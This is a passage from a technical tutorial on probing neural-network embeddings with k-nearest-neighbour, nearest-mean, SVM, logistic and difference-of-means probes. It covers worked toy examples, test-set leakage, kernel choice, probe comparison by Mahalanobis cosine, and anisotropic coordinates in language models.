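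For a probe, the bound would be most useful for working out, from the 1-NN error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve. With unlimited data, a 1-NN error of 30 per cent would imply that every classifier, however complex, is wrong at least 18 per cent of the time on that embedding, so a poor score would prove that the embedding lacks some of the information needed to predict the label.

With a finite bank this inference fails, because the nearest neighbour may not be near. A ball of radius r in d dimensions holds a share of the data roughly proportional to r^d, so the distance to the k-th neighbour among n points is about

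(k/n)^(1/d)

as *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) restates the classical result. If the data fill a region about one unit wide, the nearest of a million points is about 0.001 away in two dimensions, 0.5 away in 20 and 0.97 away in 512. At such distances the neighbour's label probabilities can be quite different from the query's.

*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) gives the finite-sample version of the bound, which adds to 2R* a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/(D+1)). Here D is the doubling dimension, which means that any ball can be covered by at most 2^D balls of half its radius. For D = 20, halving the extra term takes about two million times as much data.

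They also show that this is too pessimistic when the classes do not overlap and the bank is larger than a critical size. The error then falls almost in proportion to 1/n. The critical size grows exponentially with D, and 1-NN does badly on some data when the bank is smaller.

*k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) proved that when k-NN predicts a number, how quickly it improves with more training data depends on the dimension of the data around the query, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates. If the embeddings lie near a ten-dimensional curved surface inside a 512-dimensional space, the relevant dimension is ten.

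### Choosing k

A larger k makes the prediction depend less on any single neighbour's label. In the example with 90 per cent A and 10 per cent B, the error falls from 18 per cent for k = 1 to 12.2 per cent for k = 3 and 10.7 per cent for k = 5, close to the minimum of 10 per cent. But a larger k also includes points further away, where the mix of labels may differ.

Under leave-one-out evaluation on the toy data, the probe labels all six points correctly with k = 1 and k = 3, but mislabels all six with k = 5. At k = 5 all the remaining points vote, and only two of them share the held-out point's class, while three belong to the other class.

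The best k should in theory grow with the bank, though more slowly, but in practice it may hardly change. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues tested eight values of k from 1 to 51 on ImageNet with several image networks (*Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, 2025). The best was always between 7 and 11, even when they swapped the bank and test images, which made the bank about 26 times smaller. High dimension may explain this. In the classical analysis of k-NN regression, the best k for a bank of n examples in d dimensions grows roughly as n^(2/(2+d)), so with d = 20 a bank 26 times as large calls for a k only about a third larger.

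Larger values of k work better on other data. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) compared a network trained on cuneiform signs with one trained on ordinary photographs, using 218 kinds of sign. The specialised network's score rose from 13.7 per cent for k = 1 to 17.0 per cent for k = 20, the largest value tested. It scored about twice as high as the other network at every k.

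Trying several values of k and reporting the best score on the test images gives the probe a small unfair advantage. In Volkov and colleagues' results for SigLIP 2, a network trained to match images with text, the best value on the test images was k = 9, which scored 86.61 per cent. Choosing k by cross-validation on the bank alone gave 86.55 per cent. The difference is negligible with 50,000 test images and eight candidate values, but the advantage can grow when k is chosen more finely. Picking the best k for each class separately, using the test labels, raised the score to 88.65 per cent without any change in the embeddings.

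### The bank

A k-NN score also depends on how many labelled examples the bank holds. Volkov and colleagues drew random banks of different sizes for SigLIP 2 and tested them on the same ImageNet images:

| Bank images per class | Accuracy with k = 1 | Accuracy with the best k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 5 | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 70.5% | 73.4% |
| 20 | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 50 | 77.3% | 80.9% |
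| 100 | 79.1% | 82.6% |
| 500 | 82.4% | 85.4% |
| All (about 1,280) | 83.7% | 86.6% |

The embeddings were the same throughout, so the 40-point difference between the first and last rows comes entirely from the bank. Two k-NN scores are comparable only if their banks are similar in size. The curve was also still rising when the images ran out, so even the last figure understates what can be decoded.

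Varied classes need the most examples. Volkov and colleagues say the smaller of their two banks held too few images of wigs to cover the variety. Wrong labels in the bank also cause errors, because the probe copies them. This affects bighorn sheep in ImageNet, because another class, "ram", contains both domestic sheep and wild bighorns.

Unequal class sizes bias the vote towards larger classes. If a bank holds 1,000 examples of A and ten of B, a plain vote with k = 21 can never return B, even for a query in the middle of the B cluster. Weighting votes by similarity helps, but *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019) warns that the largest classes can still dominate at small temperatures if k is too large. Drawing the same number of examples from each class removes the bias but makes the bank smaller. Overall accuracy can hide the problem, because a probe that always returned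 A would be right 99 per cent of the time on test data with the same proportions, although its accuracy averaged over the two classes would be only 50 per cent.

Most of the computation in k-NN happens at prediction, since fitting takes only one pass of the data through the network. Wu and colleagues stored all 1.28 million ImageNet training images as embeddings of 128 numbers each, which took about 600 MB. Comparing one query with all of them took 20 milliseconds on a graphics processor. At that rate, the 50,000 test images would take about 17 minutes. Storage and search time grow with the length of the embedding, so storing 2,048 numbers per image would take about 10 GB.

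A linear probe takes less computation to apply than a k-NN probe, but it has to be trained first. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) trained its linear probe for 100 passes over the data, while its k-NN probe needed no training. This makes k-NN convenient for checking many versions of a network.

### Near-duplicates

If the bank contains a slightly cropped or recoloured copy of a test image, that copy is probably the image's nearest neighbour. The probe then gets the label right even if the embedding encodes nothing about the class. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the labels are unrelated to the embeddings, but 30 per cent of test images have a copy in the bank with the same label. A 1-NN probe will score about 65 per cent, because it will get the 30 per cent with copies right and about half of the rest.

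Such copies are common even in well-known collections. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for them by running a nearest-neighbour search in a network's embedding space and inspecting the closest pairs by eye. They found duplicates, mostly in the training set, for 3.3 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10 per cent in the related CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, a standard network misclassified 26.1 per cent of all test images but only 2.9 per cent of those with a copy in the training set. After Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, error rates rose by 2.7 points on average, and the ranking of the networks did not change.

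Removing identical files is not enough. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) studied collections of malicious programs displayed as images, where different program files can produce identical pictures. In the worst collection, 50.6 per cent of test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. When they kept each group of near-duplicates entirely in either the training set or the test set, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of the seven benchmarks they retrained on, and the drop on the other two was not significant.

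But leakage does not always inflate a score. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of computer hardware, put near-duplicates of 37 per cent of its test images back into the training data. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points against human labels but by 3.0 points against labels from another AI model, because that model tended to give copies of an image the same label even when it was wrong.

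A k-NN probe with a small k is probably more affected by copies of test examples in the training set than the trained networks used in all these experiments, since one copy can decide the whole prediction. In *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), a study of solar cells, 56.9 per cent of test devices in a random split had the same description as a training device, and the nearest-neighbour model averaged only three devices. Almost 96 per cent of the test devices also came from a publication that had devices in the training set. For data like these, all devices from the same publication have to go on the same side of the split.

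### Nearest class mean

The nearest-class-mean probe replaces the bank with one point per class, the average of that class's embeddings, and gives each query the label of the closest average. It has no k to choose, and for ImageNet it stores 1,000 vectors instead of 1.28 million. A fully collapsed network classifies by the same rule, which assigned the toy point q to A in the previous section.

Despite its name, the nearest-mean probe behaves more like a linear probe than like k-NN. Its boundary between two classes is the flat surface of points equally far from both class means. It fails on the exclusive-or pattern because both class means are at or very near the origin, so the distances to them carry almost no information about the label.

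If each class forms a single cluster, averaging its examples can help by cancelling out their individual peculiarities. Volkov and colleagues compared averaging with nearest-neighbour search, using text phrases as the labelled examples. SigLIP 2 places images and phrases in the same space, so an image can take the label of the closest phrase, such as "a bad photo of the canoe". With eight phrases for each of the 1,000 classes, the single nearest phrase gave the right label for 83.9 per cent of images, and a vote among the 11 nearest gave it for 84.4 per cent. Averaging each class's eight phrases and choosing the nearest average raised this to 85.1 per cent.

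Class averages don't show how widely a class is spread. Suppose that along one coordinate class A has points at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and class B has points at 13, 13.5 and 14. The means are 5 and 13.5, so a probe that picks the class with the nearest mean has its boundary at 9.25 and assigns the A point at 10 to class B. Under leave-one-out evaluation, 1-NN labels that point correctly because its nearest neighbour is the A point at 8.

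## How a support vector machine probe works

The nearest-mean probe in the last example misclassified the A point at 10. An SVM would put its boundary at 11.5, halfway between that point and the closest B point at 13, and would classify all nine points correctly.

### The widest margin

Give every embedding h_i in class B the label y_i = +1 and every one in class A the label −1. A linear SVM computes the score

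f(h) = w · h + b

and predicts B if it is positive and A if it is negative. The points with a score of zero form a flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the weight vector w is perpendicular to it.

To find how far a point h is from the surface, start at h and move a distance r against the direction of w until the score is zero. The end point is h − r w/‖w‖, so w · h − r‖w‖ + b = 0, which gives

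r = f(h) / ‖w‖

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the same argument. The distance is signed: positive on B's side and negative on A's.

Doubling both w and b doubles every score but leaves the surface where it was. This freedom allows a convenient choice of scale, in which the closest points on the two sides score exactly +1 and −1. Each of them is then 1/‖w‖ from the surface, and the empty band between the classes is 2/‖w‖ wide. That width is the margin, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest w. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, states the problem as

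minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y_i(w · h_i + b) ≥ 1 for every i

It is called the hard-margin problem because it allows no point inside the band.

The toy data set is small enough to solve by inspection. Its closest points of opposite classes, (1, 1) and (3, 1), are 2 apart, so no empty band between the classes can be wider than 2. The vertical line x = 2 runs down the middle of a band that wide. This line has w = (1, 0) and b = −2, so the score is x − 2. The A points score −2, −2 and −1, and the B points score 1, 2 and 2. The unlabelled point q = (1, 3) scores −1, so the probe assigns it to class A.

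A linear SVM predicts a point's class from its distance to a surface, not from its distances to other examples. The point (1, 300) also scores −1, although it is 297 away from q and about as far from all the labelled points. A 1-NN probe would put it in class B, because its nearest labelled point is (4, 3).

### Slack

Suppose someone adds a seventh point at (3.5, 1) and labels it A. It lies inside the triangle formed by the three B points, so no straight line separates the classes and the hard-margin problem has no solution. Classes in real embeddings often overlap like this.

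Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, dealt with overlap by allowing violations at a price. Each point gets a slack ξ_i ≥ 0, the amount by which it misses the required score, and the usual form of the problem becomes

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i subject to y_i(w · h_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i for every i

A slack between 0 and 1 means the point is inside the band but still on its own side of the boundary, and a slack above 1 means it is misclassified. If the boundary stayed at x = 2, the new point would score +1.5 when it should score −1 or less, so its slack would be 2.5.

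The total slack is at least as large as the number of misclassified training points. Minimising that number directly is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve every case. The version with slack has a single minimum value that standard software finds quickly.

The penalty C is the weight on slack in the SVM's training objective. Raising C reduces margin violations and gets more training points right, but narrows the margin. Like k in a k-NN probe, C should be chosen without using the test embeddings.

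### The dual form and support vectors

The same problem can be written in terms of the training points. Attach a multiplier α_i ≥ 0 to each constraint of the hard-margin problem and subtract the constraints from the objective:

L = ½‖w‖² − Σ α_i [y_i(w · h_i + b) − 1]

At the solution, the derivatives of L with respect to w and b are zero. This gives two conditions:

w = Σ α_i y_i h_i and Σ α_i y_i = 0

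Substituting them back removes w and b and leaves the dual problem, which has one unknown per training point:

maximise Σ α_i − ½ Σ Σ α_i α_j y_i y_j (h_i · h_j)

subject to α_i ≥ 0 and Σ α_i y_i = 0. Slack adds only a ceiling, α_i ≤ C.

A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint is tight, so every point outside the band has α_i = 0 and drops out of the sum for w. The points with positive multipliers are the support vectors. In the toy data they are (1, 1) and (3, 1), each with a multiplier of ½, which gives w = ½(3, 1) − ½(1, 1) = (1, 0). The other four points could move anywhere on their own side of the band without changing the boundary.

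When the classes are separable, leaving out a training point that is not a support vector does not change the boundary, so the SVM still classifies that point correctly. Only support vectors can be leave-one-out errors. Cortes and Vapnik therefore bound the expected test error by the expected share of training points that are support vectors. In one of their experiments, the share was as low as 3 per cent in a space with about a billion dimensions. For the toy data the share is a third, which is pessimistic, because leaving out either support vector moves the line by only half a unit and the SVM still classifies the omitted point correctly.

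With a Gaussian kernel, described below, there is some basis for using the number of support vectors to measure how entangled two classes are. Steinwart showed in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines* that, as the data grow, the share of training examples that become support vectors tends to twice the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If that classifier confused the two classes 10 per cent of the time, the share would tend to 20 per cent.

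When embeddings are wide and examples are few, the number of support vectors may not give a useful bound on the error. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) studies when every training example becomes a support vector. If n examples vary equally in all directions, this happens once the embedding has on the order of n log n coordinates. For 600 examples that is about 3,800, fewer than many language models have in a layer. The SVM may still classify new points well, but the bound on its error is then 100 per cent. Real embeddings vary mostly along a small number of directions, so at a given width, this should happen only with fewer examples than the calculation suggests.

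### From a flat boundary to a smoothed vote

The dual problem uses the embeddings only through their dot products h_i · h_j, and scoring a new point uses that point only through its dot products with the support vectors. Replacing every dot product with a kernel K(u, v) gives a linear SVM in a different space without computing coordinates in that space.

Burges gives an example that can be checked by hand. For points with two coordinates, (u · v)² is the ordinary dot product of φ(u) and φ(v), where

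φ(u) = (u₁², √2 u₁u₂, u₂²)

In the exclusive-or pattern, u₁u₂ is close to 1 for class A and close to −1 for class B. A flat surface in the three-dimensional space therefore separates classes that no line could separate in the plane.

The most common curved choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), whose space has infinitely many dimensions. The score becomes

f(h) = Σ α_i y_i exp(−γ‖h − h_i‖²) + b

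where the sum runs over the support vectors. Here the distances between examples return. Each support vector casts a vote for its own class, and its weight falls with its distance from h.

This is close to a k-NN vote without a cut-off at k. *Advanced Astroinformatics for Variable Star Classification* (2020) describes the simplest version, Parzen windows classification, in which all the training points vote and the kernel alone sets their weights. For the toy point q, such a vote comes out as follows:

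| γ | Vote for A | Vote for B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.154 | 0.0005 | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.857 | 1.021 | 64.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.846 | 2.672 | 51.6% |

The nearest point, (0, 2), accounts for 88 per cent of A's vote when γ = 1, but all six points count almost equally when γ = 0.01.

Unlike this vote, an SVM learns the multipliers α_i, sets them to zero for most points far from the boundary, and adds a constant b. *Kernel methods in machine learning* explains that a vote with equal weights within each class assigns a point to the class whose mean is nearer in the kernel's space, if the two means are equally far from the origin. That rule and the SVM both have flat boundaries in this space, but the boundaries usually have quite different orientations.

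Far from the training data, a Gaussian SVM's prediction depends almost entirely on the constant b, because the support vectors' contributions shrink towards zero. Every remote point therefore gets the same prediction. A k-NN probe still uses the k nearest neighbours, however distant.

### What γ does

The scikit-learn documentation page *RBF SVM parameters* suggests thinking of γ as the inverse of a support vector's radius of influence. More exactly, a support vector's influence falls to 37 per cent of its maximum at a distance of 1/√γ.

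When γ is very small, exp(−γd²) is close to 1 − γd². Substituting this into the score makes it approximately linear in h, because the ‖h‖² terms are multiplied by Σ α_i y_i, which is zero. Keerthi and Lin, in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, proved that as γ approaches zero, the classifier converges to a linear SVM if C grows in proportion to 1/γ. If C stays fixed, the classifier eventually assigns every input to the larger class.

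At the other extreme, with a large γ and a large enough C, the SVM assigns a small region around each training point of the smaller class to that class, and the rest of the space to the larger one. It classifies its training data perfectly, but under leave-one-out evaluation it gets every point of the smaller class wrong. With 90 examples of A and ten of B, it would score 90 per cent, the same as always guessing A. A Gaussian probe that does no better than guessing may therefore have the wrong γ, and the property may still be decodable.

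A sensible γ depends on the scale of the embeddings. In Sadeghi and Becker's Gemma model, the within-class variance is at least 4,000 per coordinate. The expected squared difference between two points of one class is twice the variance, so a typical coordinate adds about 8,000 to their squared distance. With γ = 1, the kernel would be so small that a computer would round it to zero.

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, avoided this by rescaling each data set so that the median distance between training points was 1. They then used cross-validation to choose γ, which gave values between 0.01 and 10 on their eleven data sets.

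Keerthi and Lin also suggest a shorter search, which finds the best C for a linear SVM and then varies γ while changing C in inverse proportion. This took 54 trials where a full grid took 441, and on ten data sets the test error was never more than about 1.2 points worse. They conclude that anyone who has searched thoroughly with the Gaussian kernel doesn't need the linear SVM. That is good advice for someone who only wants accurate predictions. A researcher probing a network should still run the linear version, because its success shows that a single direction carries the property, which is stronger evidence about the network than success with a flexible probe.

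### Logistic regression and difference of means

Many linear probes use logistic regression instead of an SVM. Logistic regression uses the same score f(h) but penalises errors differently. For a point with m = y f(h), the SVM's slack is max(0, 1 − m), while the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). At m = 2 the slack is zero and the logistic loss is 0.13, so a point that is correctly classified and far from the boundary still has a small influence on a logistic probe. At m = −1.5, where the point is misclassified, the slack is 2.5 and the logistic loss is 1.7.

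In practice, SVM and logistic regression probes often find similar directions. By the maximum-margin theorem, logistic regression trained without a penalty on separable classes approaches the SVM's direction. Logistic regression also converts its score into a probability, while an SVM needs an extra calibration step to do so.

A difference-of-means probe is simpler still because it needs no optimisation. It sets w to the mean embedding of one class minus the mean embedding of the other. If the boundary is halfway between the means, this is the nearest-class-mean probe. In the toy data, w is proportional to (10, 1), which is about six degrees from the SVM's direction.

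Distant points affect a difference-of-means probe much more than an SVM. If the B point (4, 3) moves to (4, 30), the SVM's boundary stays at x = 2. But the mean of B moves up by 9, which tilts the difference-of-means boundary and puts the other two B points on A's side.

The SVM has the opposite weakness, because when C is large, a few mislabelled points near the boundary can determine its position. Lowering C lets more of the points influence the boundary. In the toy example, the boundary is the hard-margin one for any C of 0.5 or more. Once C falls to about 0.046, all six multipliers equal C, their upper limit, so every point counts equally and w points along (10, 1), the same direction as difference of means.

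Because difference of means ignores spread, it can also choose a poor direction. Suppose the class means differ by 1 along each of two coordinates, and the spread within each class is bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 0.2 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second. The difference-of-means direction, (1, 1), weights both coordinates equally, so noise from the second obscures the separation along the first, and the AUROC is about 0.76. Linear discriminant analysis, a much older method developed by Ronald Fisher, divides the difference of means by the covariance within the classes. It weights the less noisy coordinate a hundred times as heavily as the other and reaches an AUROC of 0.9998.

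### One direction, two features

All these linear probes share a blind spot, which shows up clearly in a puzzle published by BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses. The puzzle is a small network that takes a short text and predicts the answers to eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text mentions food or a country. It is more than 95 per cent accurate on each question.

Logistic probes on a hidden layer with 64 activations scored an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties, but only 0.487 for "country", which is no better than chance. A small neural network used as a probe scored 0.987 for "country" on the same activations, so they did contain information about it.

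The information about whether a text mentioned a country lay along the same direction as "food". The sign of an embedding's projection onto that direction showed whether the text mentioned food, and the size showed whether it mentioned a country. Texts that mentioned a country had projections close to zero, while the others had large positive or negative projections. The squared projection alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. The two properties were statistically independent in the data, so the network was not exploiting a correlation between them.

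A linear probe fails here because its score either only rises or only falls along w, so it can't be high in the middle of a line and low at both ends. A nearest-class-mean rule did no better, with 49.5 per cent accuracy. The kernel (u · v)² would suit this case because it includes squared coordinates. A Gaussian SVM or a k-NN probe could also represent the boundary in principle.

In a follow-up experiment, training a network to hide "country" from a linear classifier reduced the linear AUROC to 0.52, but a nonlinear probe still reached 0.97. A linear probe at chance level is therefore poor evidence that a property is missing, although these networks are tiny and don't show how often large models store properties this way.

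### Reading a fitted probe

The score of a linear probe is b plus a sum of terms w_j h_j, one per coordinate, so the fitted weights also let us calculate exactly how much each coordinate contributes to a prediction. But if two coordinates are copies of each other, the shortest w splits the weight evenly between them, and each looks half as important as it would alone.

A Gaussian SVM or a k-NN probe has no such list of weights. Bley and colleagues supply one by rewriting both classifiers as three-layer networks with exactly the same decision boundary. Their construction starts from the difference between the squared distances from h to two labelled points, u from the positive class and v from the negative:

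‖h − v‖² − ‖h − u‖² = 2(u − v) · (h − (u + v)/2)

The terms in ‖h‖² cancel, so the right-hand side is linear in h. The rewritten network has one such linear unit for every pair of opposite-class points. For the SVM, two further layers take a smooth maximum over the positive support vectors and a smooth minimum over the negative ones, and the multipliers α_i enter as biases.

For k-NN with odd k, the later layers use ranks. The class whose r-th nearest point is closer to q wins the vote, where r = (k + 1)/2. With k = 3 in the toy data, r is 2. The second-nearest A point to q is (1, 1), at distance 2, and the second-nearest B point is (4, 3), at distance 3, so A wins.

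The deciding unit's value, 9 − 4 = 5 in favour of A, can be split by coordinate. The x coordinate contributes +9, since q matches (1, 1) in x and is 3 away from (4, 3). The y coordinate contributes −4, since q matches (4, 3) in y and is 2 away from (1, 1). The prediction of A rests on x, while y counts against it. The full method works on the same principle, but it shares the credit among several pairs around the deciding one and lets the user adjust the reference point.

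Bley and colleagues tested the attributions by removing features in order of attributed importance and recording how soon the prediction flipped. For k-NN, their method beat two standard alternatives on nine of eleven data sets. For SVMs, it ranked first or second on eight. The method takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice.

These tests used tabular data, chemistry data and two small sets of medical images, but no network embeddings. An attribution to "sugar" in a table of wines can be understood directly, whereas an attribution to coordinate 217 of an embedding would still leave someone to find out what that coordinate encodes.

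### Comparing two probes

Researchers often compare two linear probes by the cosine between their weight vectors. If a probe for false statements about geography points in the same direction as one for false statements about ethics, the network may represent both kinds of falsehood similarly. But the cosine counts every coordinate equally, even those that hardly vary across the embeddings and so have little effect on predictions.

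Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, met this problem in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model whose embeddings have 8,192 coordinates but, on their data, an effective dimension below 100. They used a Mahalanobis cosine instead, which weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test embeddings:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

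The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, suppose the probes' weight vectors are w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (1, 10), and the embeddings' two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The plain cosine is 0.10, which makes the probes look almost unrelated, but the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.995, so they would rank nearly all the embeddings in the same order.

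Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicts how well a probe transfers from one data set to another. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained a logistic probe on one data set and a reference probe on half of another. They compared the two probes' directions and measured the first probe's AUROC on the other half of the second data set. Across pairs of ten truthfulness data sets, a linear fit predicting AUROC from the Mahalanobis cosine had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.44 for the plain cosine. Over eight combinations of model, layer and subject, R² ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for the Mahalanobis cosine and from 0.06 to 0.72 for the plain cosine.

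They also explain why the relationship is nearly straight. Let s be the distance between the two class means along the probe's direction, divided by the spread within the classes. If the classes are balanced and their scores are bell-shaped, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the reference probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both curves flatten as s grows, and the flattening almost cancels:

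| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

The line has to bend near the top, since an AUROC cannot exceed 1.

The result depends on the kind of reference probe, with R² falling to 0.79 for a difference-of-means probe. The experiments used logistic regression and linear discriminants, so the relationship is untested for SVM weight vectors. It also requires the whole covariance matrix. Using only the variance of each coordinate reduced R² on general language benchmarks from 0.936 to 0.002.

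Computing the measure requires labelled data from the target task to train the reference probe, and anyone with those labels can measure transfer directly. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining why a probe transfers than for predicting transfer to a task without labels.

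## When distances in an embedding mislead

An embedding can encode a property clearly even when the distances between its points barely reflect it. Most training losses do not fix the scale of each coordinate, and high-dimensional spaces cause further problems. Each problem has a usual correction, but all of these corrections have drawbacks.

### Scale

Multiply the second coordinate of every toy point by 10, as if someone had switched from centimetres to millimetres. The unlabelled point q moves from (1, 3) to (1, 30), and its distances change as follows:

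| Point before rescaling | Class | Distance from q before | Distance from q after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | A | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| (1, 1) | A | 2.00 | 20.00 |
| (3, 1) | B | 2.83 | 20.10 |
| (4, 3) | B | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| (0, 0) | A | 3.16 | 30.02 |
| (4, 0) | B | 4.24 | 30.15 |

The nearest neighbour is now a B point, so 1-NN changes its answer for q from A to B. With k = 3 or k = 5 the answer is still A. Under leave-one-out evaluation, 1-NN also drops from labelling all six points correctly to labelling only one correctly. The embedding has lost no information, since dividing by 10 restores it.

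The linear SVM keeps its boundary at x = 2 only because of where the toy points lie. Rescaling moves its two support vectors from (1, 1) and (3, 1) to (1, 10) and (3, 10). They still differ only in the first coordinate, so the boundary depends only on that coordinate. With just two labelled points, A at (0, 0) and B at (2, 2), the boundary would be the line x + y = 2, and (3, 0) would be classified as B. After the same rescaling, the boundary is almost horizontal and (3, 0) is classified as A. Rescaling never makes separable classes inseparable, but it can change which separating surface has the widest margin.

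The usual correction is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both estimated on the labelled points. In the toy data, q is then 1.10 from the nearest A point and 1.73 from the nearest B point, regardless of the second coordinate's original units.

Standardising also gives noise the same weight as signal. Suppose one coordinate is −1 for class A and +1 for class B, and 100 others contain only noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Points in the same class are about 0.14 apart and points in different classes about 2 apart, so k-NN is always right. After standardising, the squared distance averages 200 within a class and 204 between classes, with a standard deviation of about 28 in both cases. A 1-NN probe would then do only somewhat better than guessing.

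### Dominant coordinates in language models

Cosine similarity adds up one term per coordinate, so a coordinate with very large values can determine almost all of it. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, their cosine is 0.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this pattern in four early transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet). They averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 supplied more than 99 per cent of the average cosine. Such embeddings are anisotropic, meaning they spread unevenly across directions, and two random tokens can have a cosine close to 1.

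A high average cosine does not necessarily harm a probe. If the large coordinate has the same value for every input, it does not affect Euclidean distances, and it mostly pushes all the cosines towards 1 together. It does more harm if it varies between inputs, because it then determines which points are neighbours. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines computed with and without the top coordinate. The R² between the two sets was 0.046 in BERT's 11th layer and 0.028 in XLNet's last, so removing one coordinate almost completely changed which pairs counted as similar. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely changed the next-token predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet.

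Maximum activation size varies widely among newer models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but peak at 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with very large activations, one or two directions can account for most of the variance, while in other models it takes hundreds of directions to account for as much.

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, encountered the problem while comparing how models represent negation in four languages. For each language, they subtracted the average activations for positive sentences from those for negated ones. In Gemma 3 4B, the resulting vectors had an average cosine of 0.960 between languages, which looks like near-perfect agreement, but it fell to 0.643 when they set one coordinate to zero. The same happened in the 12B version, but in the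 1B version the cosine rose from 0.540 to 0.642. In the Qwen and Llama models, removing the largest coordinate changed the average by at most 0.002. The Gemma coordinate had almost no effect on whether adding these vectors could insert or remove a negation in the model's translations.

The choice of token also matters. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that every transformer examined so far has a few coordinates with enormous values, which are concentrated at a single token position and stay largely the same from one input to the next. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that in Qwen3-4B the affected token's hidden state is nearly the same whatever the input. A probe on that token would have little information for telling inputs apart.

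If one token always has the value 8,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero, averaging over tokens makes that coordinate depend on the length of the text. The mean is about 800 for a text of 10 tokens and 400 for a text of 20, so k-NN would mostly retrieve texts of similar length. Leaving that token out of the average avoids the problem.

These outliers are avoidable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters that Park and colleagues trained without them by changing the optimiser. Anisotropy also occurs outside transformers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. The final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 for averages of the model's token outputs.

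Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text models to test when another measure works better than cosine. The study scored each measure by how well it ranked sentence pairs against reference labels. In the ten models that spread their variance well across coordinates, no alternative beat cosine by a useful amount. In the other nine, mostly plain language models with no further training for similarity, one coordinate held more than 1 per cent of the variance. In these models, a measure that compares only the rank order of the coordinates beat cosine by 0.053 in rank correlation, a sizeable gain given cosine's average of 0.324.

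### Removing directions and whitening

Standardising also helps when a few coordinates dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the corrected cosines matched human ratings of word similarity. Standardising helped most consistently, and it raised the scores of late layers that had scored much lower than the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also had very high variance.

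Another option is to delete the directions with the most variance. When Parupudi removed the top ten directions from the nine anisotropic models, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions did little to close the gap between cosine and the best alternative. In the ten well-spread models, removing the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because their leading directions contained useful information.

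Whitening goes further than standardising, because it also removes correlations between coordinates. If μ is the mean embedding and Σ the covariance matrix, the whitened embedding is

w = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

and every direction then has a variance of 1. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) reports that whitening improved the average score on seven sentence-similarity tasks for every model tested, from 39.4 to 67.6 in the case of T5-large.

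The best recent evidence on nearest neighbours comes from *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which set out to predict how well 70 image networks would perform once connected to a language model. It started from an existing score that checks whether images with nearby embeddings have captions with nearby embeddings. Whitening both the image and caption embeddings raised the score's rank correlation with actual performance from 0.422 to 0.749.

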